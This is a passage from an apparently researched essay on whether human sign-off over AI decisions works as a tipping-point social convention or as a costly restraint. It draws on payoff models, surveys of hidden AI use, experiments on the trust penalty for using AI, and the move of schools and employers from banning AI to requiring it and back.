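At *g* = 3, even a majority of 60% could delegate without bringing the others along. At *g* = 8, one firm in five is enough. Above 10 the norm collapses with no minority at all, because a firm gains by delegating even when every other firm disapproves. (The tipping point in the blue and green experiment fell in the same way as the benefit of switching rose relative to the penalty.)

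Suppose *g* starts at 3 and rises by 1 each year as the software improves, while 2% of firms always delegate. The other firms keep sign-off until *g* passes 9.8. A regulator who counted signatures once a year would find 98% compliance in each of the first seven counts and almost none in the eighth. Between the first and seventh counts, the minority needed to overturn the norm would shrink from 70% to 10%. Compliance would give no warning of this because it depends only on whether *g* is above or below the penalty, not on the size of the gap.

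Firms differ, so those with the most to gain would probably abandon the norm early and give some warning. But there can be very few early departures, as in Granovetter's model of crowds. Comparing what a firm would save by delegating to AI with what it would lose if caught would give a better warning, even in years when no firm has tried delegating.

The example also shows why no single critical-mass figure could apply to sign-off for long. A committed 15% of firms would be too few to change the norm at *g* = 8 but enough at *g* = 9. After the change, nobody would be left to impose the penalty, and *g* would have to fall below zero before a firm would bring back its reviewers on its own.

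A modest fixed fine would help more than its size suggests. Adding a fine of 4 to the social penalty would raise the tipping point at *g* = 8 from 20% to 60%. If firms had already abandoned sign-off, the fine would also bring them back to it once *g* fell below 4.

### Where sign-off looks like a convention

The best case for this reading comes from fields where a decision has little effect unless other people accept it. A pharmacist has to fill a prescription, and an insurer usually has to pay for it. If the patient is harmed, a court will commonly ask whether the doctor did what competent colleagues would have done. A hospital that delegated prescribing to AI while the rest of the profession still required human sign-off would struggle to defend itself. This liability rises and falls with the share of the profession that keeps the norm, as the penalty does in the example.

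In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI, but fully autonomous decisions in only 2%. According to Tech Monitor, 84% of the firms surveyed had a person or team accountable for AI. These figures are consistent with firms following a shared standard, but also with the software of 2024 not yet being good enough to trust, so they can't establish whether human authority was a convention or a costly restraint.

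People have had the same argument about rivalry between states. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build superintelligent AI is a trust dilemma, not the prisoner's dilemma usually assumed, because the race would endanger the states taking part. A trust dilemma is a coordination game in which both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each would rather race than be the only one holding back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by adjusting a payoff table. When the benefits of cooperation raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, it has a higher payoff than racing alone, so neither side has a reason to break away.

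The argument extends to a firm only if delegation could seriously harm the firm itself and its managers believe that. A bank thinking of letting software run its whole loan book might find it persuasive, but it has less force for a clinic using software to renew prescriptions for cholesterol tablets.

### Where it looks like a costly restraint

A trading firm that waits for a person to approve each order will lose the best prices to a firm that doesn't wait. The advantage of not waiting grows as more rivals wait, because being fast is most valuable when everyone else is slow. Schelling noticed the same thing about whaling, where the more other ships limit their catch, the more whales there are for a ship outside the agreement. Full compliance makes a norm secure in a coordination game, but in a market like this one it makes breaking the norm most tempting.

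In hiring, hardly anyone can see when an employer breaks the norm. An employer with a thousand applications saves weeks of reading by letting software reject most of them, whatever other employers do. Rejected applicants seldom learn whether a person looked at their application, so they have nothing specific to resent.

Armed forces pose a further problem because an enemy's disapproval does not deter them. The US Department of War issued three memoranda in January 2026 that set out an "AI-first" agenda, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth as telling commanders in a memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo concerns how fast the military adopts AI, not whether a person approves each strike. But an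 institution that accepts this reasoning may start to penalise caution. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that barriers in areas such as testing and evaluation now counted as "operational risks". An officer who insisted on another check might then have to justify the delay.

A field can also move from one game to the other. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises a global survey that described "traditional manual oversight" as a poor fit for the technology. In July 2026 CIO Dive reported another survey, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. The 93% is not comparable with the Bank of England's 2% from two years earlier, because the Bank counted uses of AI and this survey counted firms. A firm can also give an agent some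 autonomy while a person still approves anything important, so the figures don't show that the norm has collapsed. Still, finance is a likely place for *g* to be rising, if it is rising anywhere.

### Parents who would buy it and ban it

The best experiment on how these pressures work with AI is about teenagers' homework. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 993 American parents the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager. Each parent named a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in a hundred then received either the subscription or cash, under rules that made it best to answer honestly.

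Parents' willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers. It rose by more than 60% as that use went from 20% to 80%.

All the parents read that AI improves writing and language work while students are using it. A randomly chosen half also read about a risk found in a field experiment, where students who had used AI freely did nearly 20% worse on quantitative reasoning once they no longer had it. The parents who read about this risk became much more pessimistic about AI's effects, but they would pay essentially as much as the others. They were, however, more likely to prefer that no student used AI, with 57% preferring this compared with 44% of the other parents.

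The result for demand is less solid than the one for peer pressure. In a second experiment with 999 parents, without the message about benefits, the warning lowered willingness to pay by about $4.20. Parents may ignore a risk mainly when something has just reminded them of what their child could miss.

Bursztyn and colleagues compare the parents' position to a prisoner's dilemma, since many would buy a product they would also like to ban. Part of their evidence fits a coordination game better. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, parents would want AI for their child even if no other child had it, yet in a smaller follow-up survey most said they would not allow it if their child's peers didn't use it. But the figures from the main experiment imply that parents would pay about $17 when only 20% of teenagers used AI, compared with about $28 at 80%, so some evidently wanted it even when few other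 teenagers used it. The parents were probably playing a mixture of the two games, as Hila would expect.

The study concerns the use of AI rather than delegation to it, since a teenager who gets help with an essay hasn't handed over the final say on anything. But it shows that people can adopt a technology faster and faster while wishing for a rule against it. Managers under competitive pressure might similarly give up human sign-off while wishing for a rule that required it.

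### Telling the two apart

Seeing firms copy one another wouldn't show which game they were playing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people competed one-on-one. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied.

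Players had an immediate reason to choose unsafe development whatever their opponent did, but they still responded to each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had just made one, and players who were behind made unsafe choices more often than players who were ahead. These findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after their planned comparisons had shown nothing. If they hold up, behaviour can spread from firm to firm even when each has its own reason to delegate.

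A more informative test would be a firm that could delegate without penalty while all its competitors kept sign-off. The firm would keep sign-off too if the norm is a coordination game, but drop it if the norm is a costly restraint. Utah's waivers come close to this test, but Doctronic, a start-up founded to automate medicine, was always likely to take one. Applications from established hospitals for the same waiver would be much stronger evidence of costly restraint in medicine.

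Researchers could also ask people to put a price on each situation. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, in which social media users were willing to pay to have the platforms deactivated across their campus for four weeks. To study sign-off, researchers could ask hospitals how much they would pay for permission to delegate if 10% of their competitors had it, and then if 90% did. A hospital that would pay nothing at 10% and a great deal at 90% is in a coordination game. One that would pay the same large sum in both cases is exercising costly restraint, and one that would pay more at 10% is in the same position as the trading firm.

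The answers would need real money behind them, because people don't always do what they say they will. After a teammate's head injury, the hockey player Don Awrey told Newsweek that he was going to start wearing a helmet and didn't care what anybody said, but Schelling noted that people who watched Boston's games on television knew he didn't wear one.

Researchers could use insurance premiums to measure part of the penalty. If insurers charge hospitals more when no person approves the software's decisions, researchers can compare the surcharge directly with the wages that delegation saves. A surcharge that shrank as more hospitals delegated would suggest a tipping point, while a constant surcharge would act like the fixed fine. Comparing regions would also help, but the Sudanese study of cutting found communities spread between the extremes, which shows that a supposed convention can fail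 that test.

The most direct evidence would come from a lapse in enforcement. If inspectors stopped checking for human sign-off and nearly all firms kept requiring it for years, the firms would be holding one another to it. If firms dropped it within months, without waiting to see what their competitors did, inspections had been stopping them from doing what they already wanted to do.

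## What do people privately think about AI making decisions?

If inspectors stopped checking for human sign-off, what happened next would depend partly on how many people at each firm wanted a person to decide. Most Americans say they want people in control of AI. In September 2026, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults, and about eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Large majorities of both parties agreed. In the same survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

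Respondents did not have to say how much money or convenience they would give up for human control. The same was true of protecting workers, which about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise. "Human control" is also vague. It could mean an off switch at an AI company or a doctor who reads every prescription renewal, and someone who insists on the off switch may see no need for the doctor's review.

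People's answers depend on which decision a poll asks about. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans opposed letting AI make a final hiring decision, while 41% opposed letting it review job applications. In the same survey, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries, published in early 2021, about six in ten people opposed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. These figures are old, and few of the people surveyed had used anything like today's chatbots.

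More recent surveys of workers show a similar pattern. *The Data is In* (Whatcott, 2025) describes a survey by Workday, which sells software for managing staff. 75% of employees were comfortable working alongside AI agents and 45% with AI assigning them tasks, but only 30% with AI managing them. The survey didn't define "managing", so some people may have pictured AI firing them and others a program arranging their shifts.

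Doubts about competence don't fully explain this reluctance. In research described by HKUST Business Review, workers trusted AI bosses much less than human ones even when both made the same decisions. If patients feel the same way about prescriptions, the norm of human authority could keep some support even after the software becomes as good as a doctor.

People's trust in AI also depends on what they compare it with. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a survey by the CV-writing company Resume Now in which 97% of American workers turned to their own judgment or a colleague's before using AI. But *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that, among 5,002 workers who already use AI, a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of other employees. Both findings can be true, because someone can consult people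 first and still side with the AI when the two disagree. The difference between ranks matters because managers usually decide whether a firm keeps human sign-off.

### How to measure what people won't say

All these figures are self-reported. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews how often people shade such answers to fit what they think others consider right. They may do so because they fear punishment, other people's judgment, or thinking less of themselves. A doctor who signs renewals without reading them could have all three fears.

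The amount of misreporting varies widely by topic. In a study of Ugandan businesses, 85% of those that had evaded tax didn't admit it. In Norway, 96% of people's answers about whether they had voted matched official records. So researchers can't apply a standard correction to a survey about AI.

Researchers can try to protect people's privacy with a list experiment, which asks only how many statements on a list they agree with. The researchers in Saudi Arabia used one to check men's sincerity. Suppose 500 doctors see three harmless statements, such as "I own a pet", and agree with 1.40 of them on average. Another 500 see the same three plus "I sometimes sign renewals without reading them", and agree with 1.75. The difference of 0.35 suggests that 35% of doctors sometimes sign renewals without reading them.

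That privacy makes the estimate less precise. If the doctors' totals have a standard deviation of one, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. It would be about three points if all 1,000 doctors answered a direct question honestly.

People also miscount, or give a number that sounds reasonable without working it out. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that compared list experiments with individual records, and in both the list was less accurate than asking directly. Among the Ugandan businesses, about 18% of the apparent admissions of tax evasion were false, compared with 5% when researchers asked directly. A list also can't reveal what a doctor hides from herself, because she has to recognize that the statement applies to her before she can count it.

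A coin toss can hide individual answers in a similar way. Each doctor tosses a coin in private, answers truthfully if it lands heads and says yes if it lands tails. If 20 out of 100 say no, they must all have tossed heads. About 50 doctors should have tossed heads, so about 30 of those 50, or 60%, truthfully said yes. But people have to trust the method. In one set of experiments, more than 79% of participants said they had completely understood the instructions, yet fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them anonymous.

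Researchers can instead ask people what others do or think. A doctor who won't admit to signing documents without reading them may be willing to say that her colleagues do it, and her guess may be based on her own habits. This method works badly when people misjudge one another, as in pluralistic ignorance, because the survey then records their misjudgments.

Paying people for accurate answers encourages them to think harder and posture less, but it requires a fact to check the answers against. A study of Australian students listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists register experiments in advance, rewards them for accurately guessing how many of their peers use generative AI and what those peers think of it. If the researchers check the guesses against the peers' own survey answers, a student who suspects the peers are lying will earn more by predicting the lie than by guessing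 what they really think.

Real choices are harder to fake than stated opinions. Researchers can give people a decision with money at stake, or observe people who don't know they are in an experiment. But behaviour doesn't reveal the motive behind it. For example, the speed at which Cigna's doctors signed rejections doesn't show whether they thought reading the claims was pointless or had too many to read.

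People's private opinions don't always differ much from what they say in surveys. *Sensitivity Bias in Surveys*, a review of thirty years of list experiments, found that the difference was often smaller than ten percentage points. *Social Desirability Strategies* describes a test of the theory that Donald Trump had many "shy" supporters in 2016. In September of that year, 32.5% of respondents said directly that they would vote for him, and a list experiment gave nearly the same figure. If ten points is a fair upper limit for the AP-NORC poll too, at least seven in ten Americans sincerely want the government to make human control of AI a priority. That is broad support for the general principle, but weak evidence of what people think about any particular decision.

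### The students who said they didn't use AI

The best-known evidence of a gap on AI comes from *Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026), a survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI, but 90% thought the average student did. One reason to look for such a gap is that, according to the paper, surveys of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points.

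The researchers think the students were hiding their own use. When asked to explain the gap, another 98 undergraduates said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being "lazy" or unable to do the work alone, according to The Hechinger Report. One respondent thought students feared expulsion. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of 19 computing students, similarly found that most hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, some by switching tabs or dimming the screen. Eight were comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly.

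Alternatively, the students may have overestimated everyone else. They hear friends talk about ChatGPT and see it open on laptops in the library, but they don't notice when someone writes an essay without it. Much the same thing may have led Princeton students to overestimate their peers' enthusiasm for drinking. In a study described in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026), people expected others to use AI communication tools more often than they would themselves. But *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people underestimate how often others use AI, so overestimation isn't a general rule.

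If the students were estimating what share of their peers used AI, the results would fit any true figure between 60% and 90%. If it was 75%, for example, the students understated their own use and overstated their peers' use by 15 points each. The University of Chicago points out that the figures for students' own use and their peers' use should roughly agree, because every student surveyed is also another student's peer.

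But that reasoning fails if the survey asked whether the average student used AI, which is how The Hechinger Report describes it. Suppose 60% of students used AI and all of them admitted it. The typical student would then be a user, and the 90% who thought so would be right. The survey would show a 30-point gap even though nobody had lied or misjudged anyone.

The follow-up survey can't establish how many students lied either, because the 98 students were guessing why other people had answered as they did. It is still good evidence that using AI embarrasses students. Records of how often students logged in to AI tools would be much more informative about how many lied.

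Even a proven gap would concern using AI as a tool, not letting AI make decisions. A student who secretly has ChatGPT draft her essays may still be horrified by the idea of software deciding her grade.

### Believing that others like AI less than they do

*Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI*, published in the *Journal of Applied Social Psychology*, reports four studies that measured attitudes instead of use. In an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with 761 more, people consistently underestimated how positively others felt about AI. This had a medium-sized effect, making them less willing to adopt AI themselves, partly because people who thought others disliked AI also expected it to be riskier and less effective.

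This finding is compatible with the Chicago survey, in which students may have overestimated how much their peers used AI. Those students were judging what others did, while these participants were judging how others felt. A person can believe both that everyone uses AI and that hardly anyone approves of it. Bicchieri calls the first kind of belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation.

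A doctor with this combination of beliefs might let software draft her letters and keep quiet about it. If she learned that her colleagues thought well of AI, she would have one less reason to hide her use of it. She might also use it more, although the studies measured only intentions. But she wouldn't necessarily stop reading renewals. The Workday survey found that far more people were comfortable working beside AI than working under it, so someone who privately likes AI tools may not want to hand decisions over to them.

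### What it costs to be seen using AI

People have good reason to keep quiet about using AI at work. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes research by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and his colleagues on how supervisors respond when a subordinate uses a chatbot. In the first study, real workers each wrote a social media post and reported how long it took. A detection program classified each post as the worker's own, written by AI or plagiarised. The 392 managers in the study saw this classification but not the post.

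Each manager then chose whether to rely on the worker's reported time or pay to check it. Relying on an honest report earned the manager $1.50, relying on an exaggerated one earned nothing, and checking earned $1.00 either way. If a manager thinks the report is honest with probability *h*, relying on it is worth 1.5*h* dollars on average, so a manager who cares only about money should rely on it if *h* is above two-thirds.

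The researchers estimated a 68% chance that a manager would rely on a worker who had written the post alone, compared with 24% for one who had used AI and 11% for one who had plagiarised. Managers who used AI themselves also trusted AI users less, and the importance of the task made no difference.

This is strong evidence of a penalty, but the game may overstate its size. A chatbot can write a post in seconds, so a worker who uses one has more room to exaggerate how long it took. A manager could trust her in most other ways and still check the time she reports. But trust also fell on standard questionnaires, and the drop remained after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the managers thought the worker was.

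Two other researchers, Martin Reimann and Oliver Schilke, found the same penalty when people volunteer that they used AI. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust fell in every one, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. But being found out can reduce trust even more than disclosing AI use, the University of Arizona reports elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that physicians also thought less of the clinical skills of peers who relied on generative AI.

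The managers who used AI themselves but still penalised it resemble the players in the blue and green experiment who privately preferred green but set penalties for choosing it. Their employees would be wrong to infer from the penalty that these managers don't use AI.

In Meyers's experiments, an explicit company policy encouraging AI use shrank the penalty enough that it was no longer statistically significant. When employers go further and demand AI use, employees seem to exaggerate how much it has helped them, according to *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026). A survey could therefore understate AI use at one company and overstate its benefits at another, depending on what employees think the boss wants to hear.

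### Relying on AI when someone is watching

To learn how much people hide, researchers need to compare what they do in private and in public. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort images into categories. The freelancers gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. An HR specialist reviewed their results, and 30% of the freelancers would get a second job at twice the pay.

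Freelancers who knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. Those who knew that the specialist would also see how often they switched did so in 26.2% of cases, and their accuracy was lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They took less of the AI's advice even though they knew that the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they would be with the same AI next time.

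Telling freelancers that the specialist already knew about their strong track records didn't help. Almog then tried to find out what was worrying them by letting each choose one quality to highlight in public feedback on their profile. When the feedback would also show whether their AI use was above or below average, the share who chose to highlight confidence in their own judgment more than doubled.

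They were right to expect a penalty. Almog later had returning freelancers rate one another and paid them only for picking accurate partners. On average, the freelancers lowered a person's rating slightly more for taking three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong.

A hospital that wanted its doctors to use their own judgment might publish how often each one overruled the software. Almog's results suggest that some doctors would respond by overruling it more often than they thought wise. The norm of human authority would appear stronger, but patients could be worse off.

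But the freelancers were taking advice and always made the final decision themselves, which people give up when they delegate. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes delegation, where a person lets an AI act without knowing what it will answer, from adoption, where the person sees the AI's suggestion and decides what to do with it. Over 24 matches of a quiz game, 23 expert players worked with 16 AI agents and made 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions. The players missed correct AI suggestions in 3.7% of opportunities and followed misleading ones in 1.5%. The experiment shows that researchers can study both kinds of reliance in the same people, but it was designed to test how well the players cooperated with AI, not whether an audience changed their choices.

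Experiments that have people choose between a human and an AI decision-maker, both in private and in public, are very hard to find. One could be run with patients whose renewals are due. Each would choose whether a doctor or a program made the decision, and the choice would be carried out. Half would choose privately, and the other half would know that their doctor would learn of the choice. Doctors could make a similar choice about their own queue, either privately or knowing that their colleagues would find out. If more people chose the program in private than when others would know, some people would be hiding their acceptance of delegation, and if fewer did, some would be hiding distrust.

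### Hidden acceptance and hidden distrust

Until someone runs such an experiment, we can only guess the direction of the gap, and it probably differs between workplaces. Where people are embarrassed to be seen relying on AI, as Almog's freelancers were, they are likely to accept AI more than they admit. If they also accept delegating decisions to it, the human-authority norm is more fragile than it looks, because some of the people defending sign-off are waiting for someone else to speak first, like Ben and Carla in the practice of ten doctors.

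Employees are more likely to hide distrust of AI where managers reward enthusiasm for it. In a 2026 survey by WalkMe, a company that sells software to help staff use other software, 54% of employees said they had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand, according to Dallas Express' *Executives Love AI, Workers Don't* (2026). Some may have just found the tools slow. But if many distrust AI and keep quiet about it, the norm of human authority has more support than anyone at the company realises. An employer who proposed to remove human sign-off might then meet unexpected resistance, and one bad mistake by the software could prompt employees to voice their distrust.

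Hidden distrust protects the norm only if people have some way to act on it. A doctor who distrusts the software can keep reading her patients' prescription renewals as long as they still come to her. If her employer starts sending them straight to the pharmacy, she would have to object openly, which she has been avoiding.

The evidence for hidden acceptance is better, because Almog randomly assigned people to be watched and measured what they did. But being watched reduced their reliance on AI by only about a seventh, and none of them had to decide whether to let the AI act alone. Many people may want to rely on AI more than they admit and still want a person to have the final say.

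## How did schools and employers go from banning AI to requiring it?

One norm about AI already seems to have flipped. In early 2023, large school districts blocked ChatGPT and large companies told their staff not to use it. By the middle of 2025, some employers were counting AI use in performance reviews, and Ohio State University had announced that all its undergraduates would learn to use AI. The dates and the reasons people gave at the time suggest that officials and managers mostly just changed the rules. If this was instead a tipping process, it would be the best evidence so far that norms about AI can tip.

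### 135 days in New York

Los Angeles, the second-largest school district in the United States, blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release. On 3 January 2023, the education department in New York City, the largest district, confirmed that it had blocked ChatGPT too. Its spokeswoman, Jenna Lyle, cited "negative impacts on student learning" and doubts about safety and accuracy (Chalkbeat, *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*). She told GovTech that the department had acted in December, after schools asked it to. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon introduced bans as well (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

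New York's block covered only the department's own devices and networks, so students could still use ChatGPT at home or on their phones. Schools that wanted to study the technology could ask for access. Some teachers objected immediately. Adam Stevens, who taught history at a Brooklyn high school, compared the alarm to earlier fears about Google and suggested a class could analyse a chatbot's answer and improve it.

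On 18 May, 135 days after officials confirmed the block, the schools chancellor, David Banks, announced in a Chalkbeat essay that the city would embrace the technology. He wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked its potential, and that students would need to understand it in their working lives. In August, the Los Angeles superintendent said his district was considering a more permissive policy.

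Schools were slower to move from allowing AI to encouraging it. RAND, a research organisation, found in surveys that 23% of American school districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2023 and 48% by autumn 2024. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to promote AI education. It created a task force and a student competition and directed the Education Department to favour AI in some teacher-training grants, but it did not require any school to teach AI. Ohio State went further in June, when it announced that it would build AI into the core undergraduate curriculum, starting with the class of 2029, so that all graduates could apply AI in their own fields.

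### From fear of leaks to fear of falling behind

Employers' reasons changed along with their rules.

| Date | Employer | New rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | JPMorgan Chase | Restricted staff use of ChatGPT | Routine controls on outside software |
| May 2023 | Samsung | Banned generative AI on company devices | Engineers had pasted confidential code into ChatGPT |
| May 2023 | Apple | Restricted ChatGPT and the coding assistant Copilot | Confidential data might leak |
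| April 2025 | Shopify | Expected everyone to use AI, and told teams to show that AI couldn't do a job before asking for more staff | People who don't learn to use AI will stagnate |
| April 2025 | Duolingo | Counted AI use in hiring and performance reviews | An early bet on mobile phones had paid off |
| June 2025 | Microsoft's developer division | Told managers to consider AI use in reviews | AI had become part of every job |

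Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and other large banks also restricted ChatGPT in February 2023. Software companies could reduce the risk of leaks. In August 2023, OpenAI began selling a version of ChatGPT for businesses and promised not to train its models on their data. A year later, JPMorgan had given about 60,000 employees an assistant that ran on OpenAI's models inside the bank's own system, so the bank could use AI without giving up its concern for confidentiality.

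More companies then began judging staff partly on their use of AI. Meta's head of human resources told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a main focus of their 2026 reviews, according to *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. A survey of such policies on the same site, *多少大厂牛马正在被强迫使用AI？* (2026), describes an internet company in Shenzhen where one department required AI to generate more than 80% of each programmer's code. The consulting firm Accenture linked AI use to promotion. At another company, the boss walked round each afternoon to check that designers had an AI tool open on their screens.

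### Breaking the bans

Some people used AI despite the bans, but the evidence on how many is poor. In an early 2023 poll by Fishbowl, a social network for professionals, about 43% of respondents said they had used AI tools for work, and 68% of those had not told their boss. Respondents were self-selected, and many may have worked for employers that had not banned AI.

Later that year, Salesforce, which sells AI software, surveyed more than 14,000 workers in 14 countries. It found that 28% were using generative AI at work and that 40% of those users, or about 11% of all the workers surveyed, had used a tool their employer had banned. In June 2026, *'Intentionally hide using AI'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned tools, a figure that appears to come from PagerDuty, another software vendor. The two surveys probably asked different questions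 of different people, so they don't show that covert use had grown sixfold. Vendors also benefit from such findings, because employers who learn that staff are using banned tools may buy approved ones.

A more independent source suggests that the bans had some effect. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI around the end of 2023 and found that employers' restrictions often kept people from using ChatGPT.

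A poll for the Walton Family Foundation in February 2023 found that 51% of American teachers had already used ChatGPT. It also found that 38% had let students use it and only 10% had caught students using it without permission. The last figure leaves out students who weren't caught, and most of these teachers probably worked in districts that hadn't banned ChatGPT.

Once employers began to demand AI use, some employees had to hide that they had worked without it. 虎嗅网's survey of workplace policies describes employees who passed off their own proposals as AI-generated so that their superiors would approve them. Hale reports that others exaggerate how much AI has helped them. Under both the bans and the requirements, managers who relied on what staff told them would have had a poor idea of how much AI their staff were using.

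### The bills arrive

AI companies charge businesses by the token, a small chunk of text, and some employers used token counts to measure how eagerly their staff had adopted AI. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard of the top 250 users among more than 85,000 staff. It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user used about 281 billion, which would have cost $1.4 million at $5 per million. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had praised an engineer for spending as much on tokens as he earned. Neither Bosworth nor Mark Zuckerberg was in the top 250. The leaderboard closed two days after news of it got out.

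Some employees ran up their token use to look productive, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". At Amazon, staff raised their scores on an internal ranking by giving AI pointless tasks. By June 2026, Amazon had scrapped the ranking, and Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). A July wire story on ABC News, *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), attributed the change to costs that had risen without a similar rise in productivity.

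In September, Meta told its engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". Its new review guidelines also dropped "usage of AI" as a criterion, according to *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026). Meta called this a clarification and said it had always judged people by their contributions, but some employees disagreed. By then, 26 employees had sued the company over layoffs in May that cut nearly 8,000 jobs. They alleged that Meta had considered token use in deciding whom to dismiss, and had kept counting tokens while people were on sick or parental leave.

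But companies were mostly abandoning a measure of AI use, not AI itself. Meta said in a September memo that AI agents were helping with 93% of its code changes, according to 龙's report for a Chinese financial news site, *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*. In October, Amazon told engineers that AI would be central to software development but that usage was not the goal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. Amazon still kept measuring AI use, according to Tilo's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026). Other employers still required a set number of tokens or hours on AI platforms in November, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

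Some bosses also began to object to what their staff produced with AI. Tobias Lütke, who wrote Shopify's 2025 memo, complained in September 2026 about "slop grenades", work so poor that colleagues have to spend extra time fixing it (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone*). The head of a recruiting company banned AI-written internal messages after receiving a large number of them (Tangermann, 2026, *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*). Experiments had already found that supervisors tend to distrust people who use AI. An employer can consistently want staff to use AI for code but not for messages, so classifying a workplace as for or against AI may miss what its norms are.

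### Schools ban it again

New York City's schools have gone further than these employers. In March 2026, the city proposed guidelines that left most decisions about students' AI use to individual teachers. Parents protested, a majority of the City Council endorsed a pause, and the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted the draft had "missed the mark".

On 2 September, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students up to eighth grade, which covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the school system. Officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 software programs. According to Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, the city also blocked ChatGPT and similar services in every grade, though up to 50,000 high school students may try five approved tools. High school students will also get two 45-minute lessons a year on AI.

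That week Los Angeles announced its own one-year moratorium for all of its estimated 378,000 students. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reported that the district blocked generative AI on students' laptops and tablets, which surprised its own school board. Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, describes a growing national movement to limit AI and screen time in schools. But most American districts remain more permissive than these two, according to Mills Rodrigo.

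The bans may be hard to keep. In November, Google announced that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to AI. The Los Angeles district was still reviewing the announcement when Yu (2026) reported on it in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* A district that opted in for this reason would be responding to Google's terms, and would have the same reason to do so whatever other districts did.

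### Was there a committed minority?

It is hard to find a social tipping point in the reversal of 2023. Students and workers who used AI hid it too well to change what anyone expected of them. Stevens and a few other teachers objected openly, but there is little sign that their example spread among teachers until the ban collapsed. The department imposed the block at schools' request, and Banks lifted it.

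The parents and teachers of 2026 fit the description much better. In New York, a coalition of teachers, students and parents launched in autumn 2025 and kept pressing for a complete moratorium. Hidalgo credits organised parents with forcing the new policy, but they did so by persuading a mayor and a chancellor. Centola's confederates had to convert the other players one at a time. These campaigners needed enough political support to change a rule for everyone, so a critical mass of 10% or 25% of parents has no special meaning here.

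Los Angeles is even less likely to be a case of tipping. Parents from the group Schools Beyond Screens came to a committee meeting to ask for restrictions and learned that the district had just imposed them.

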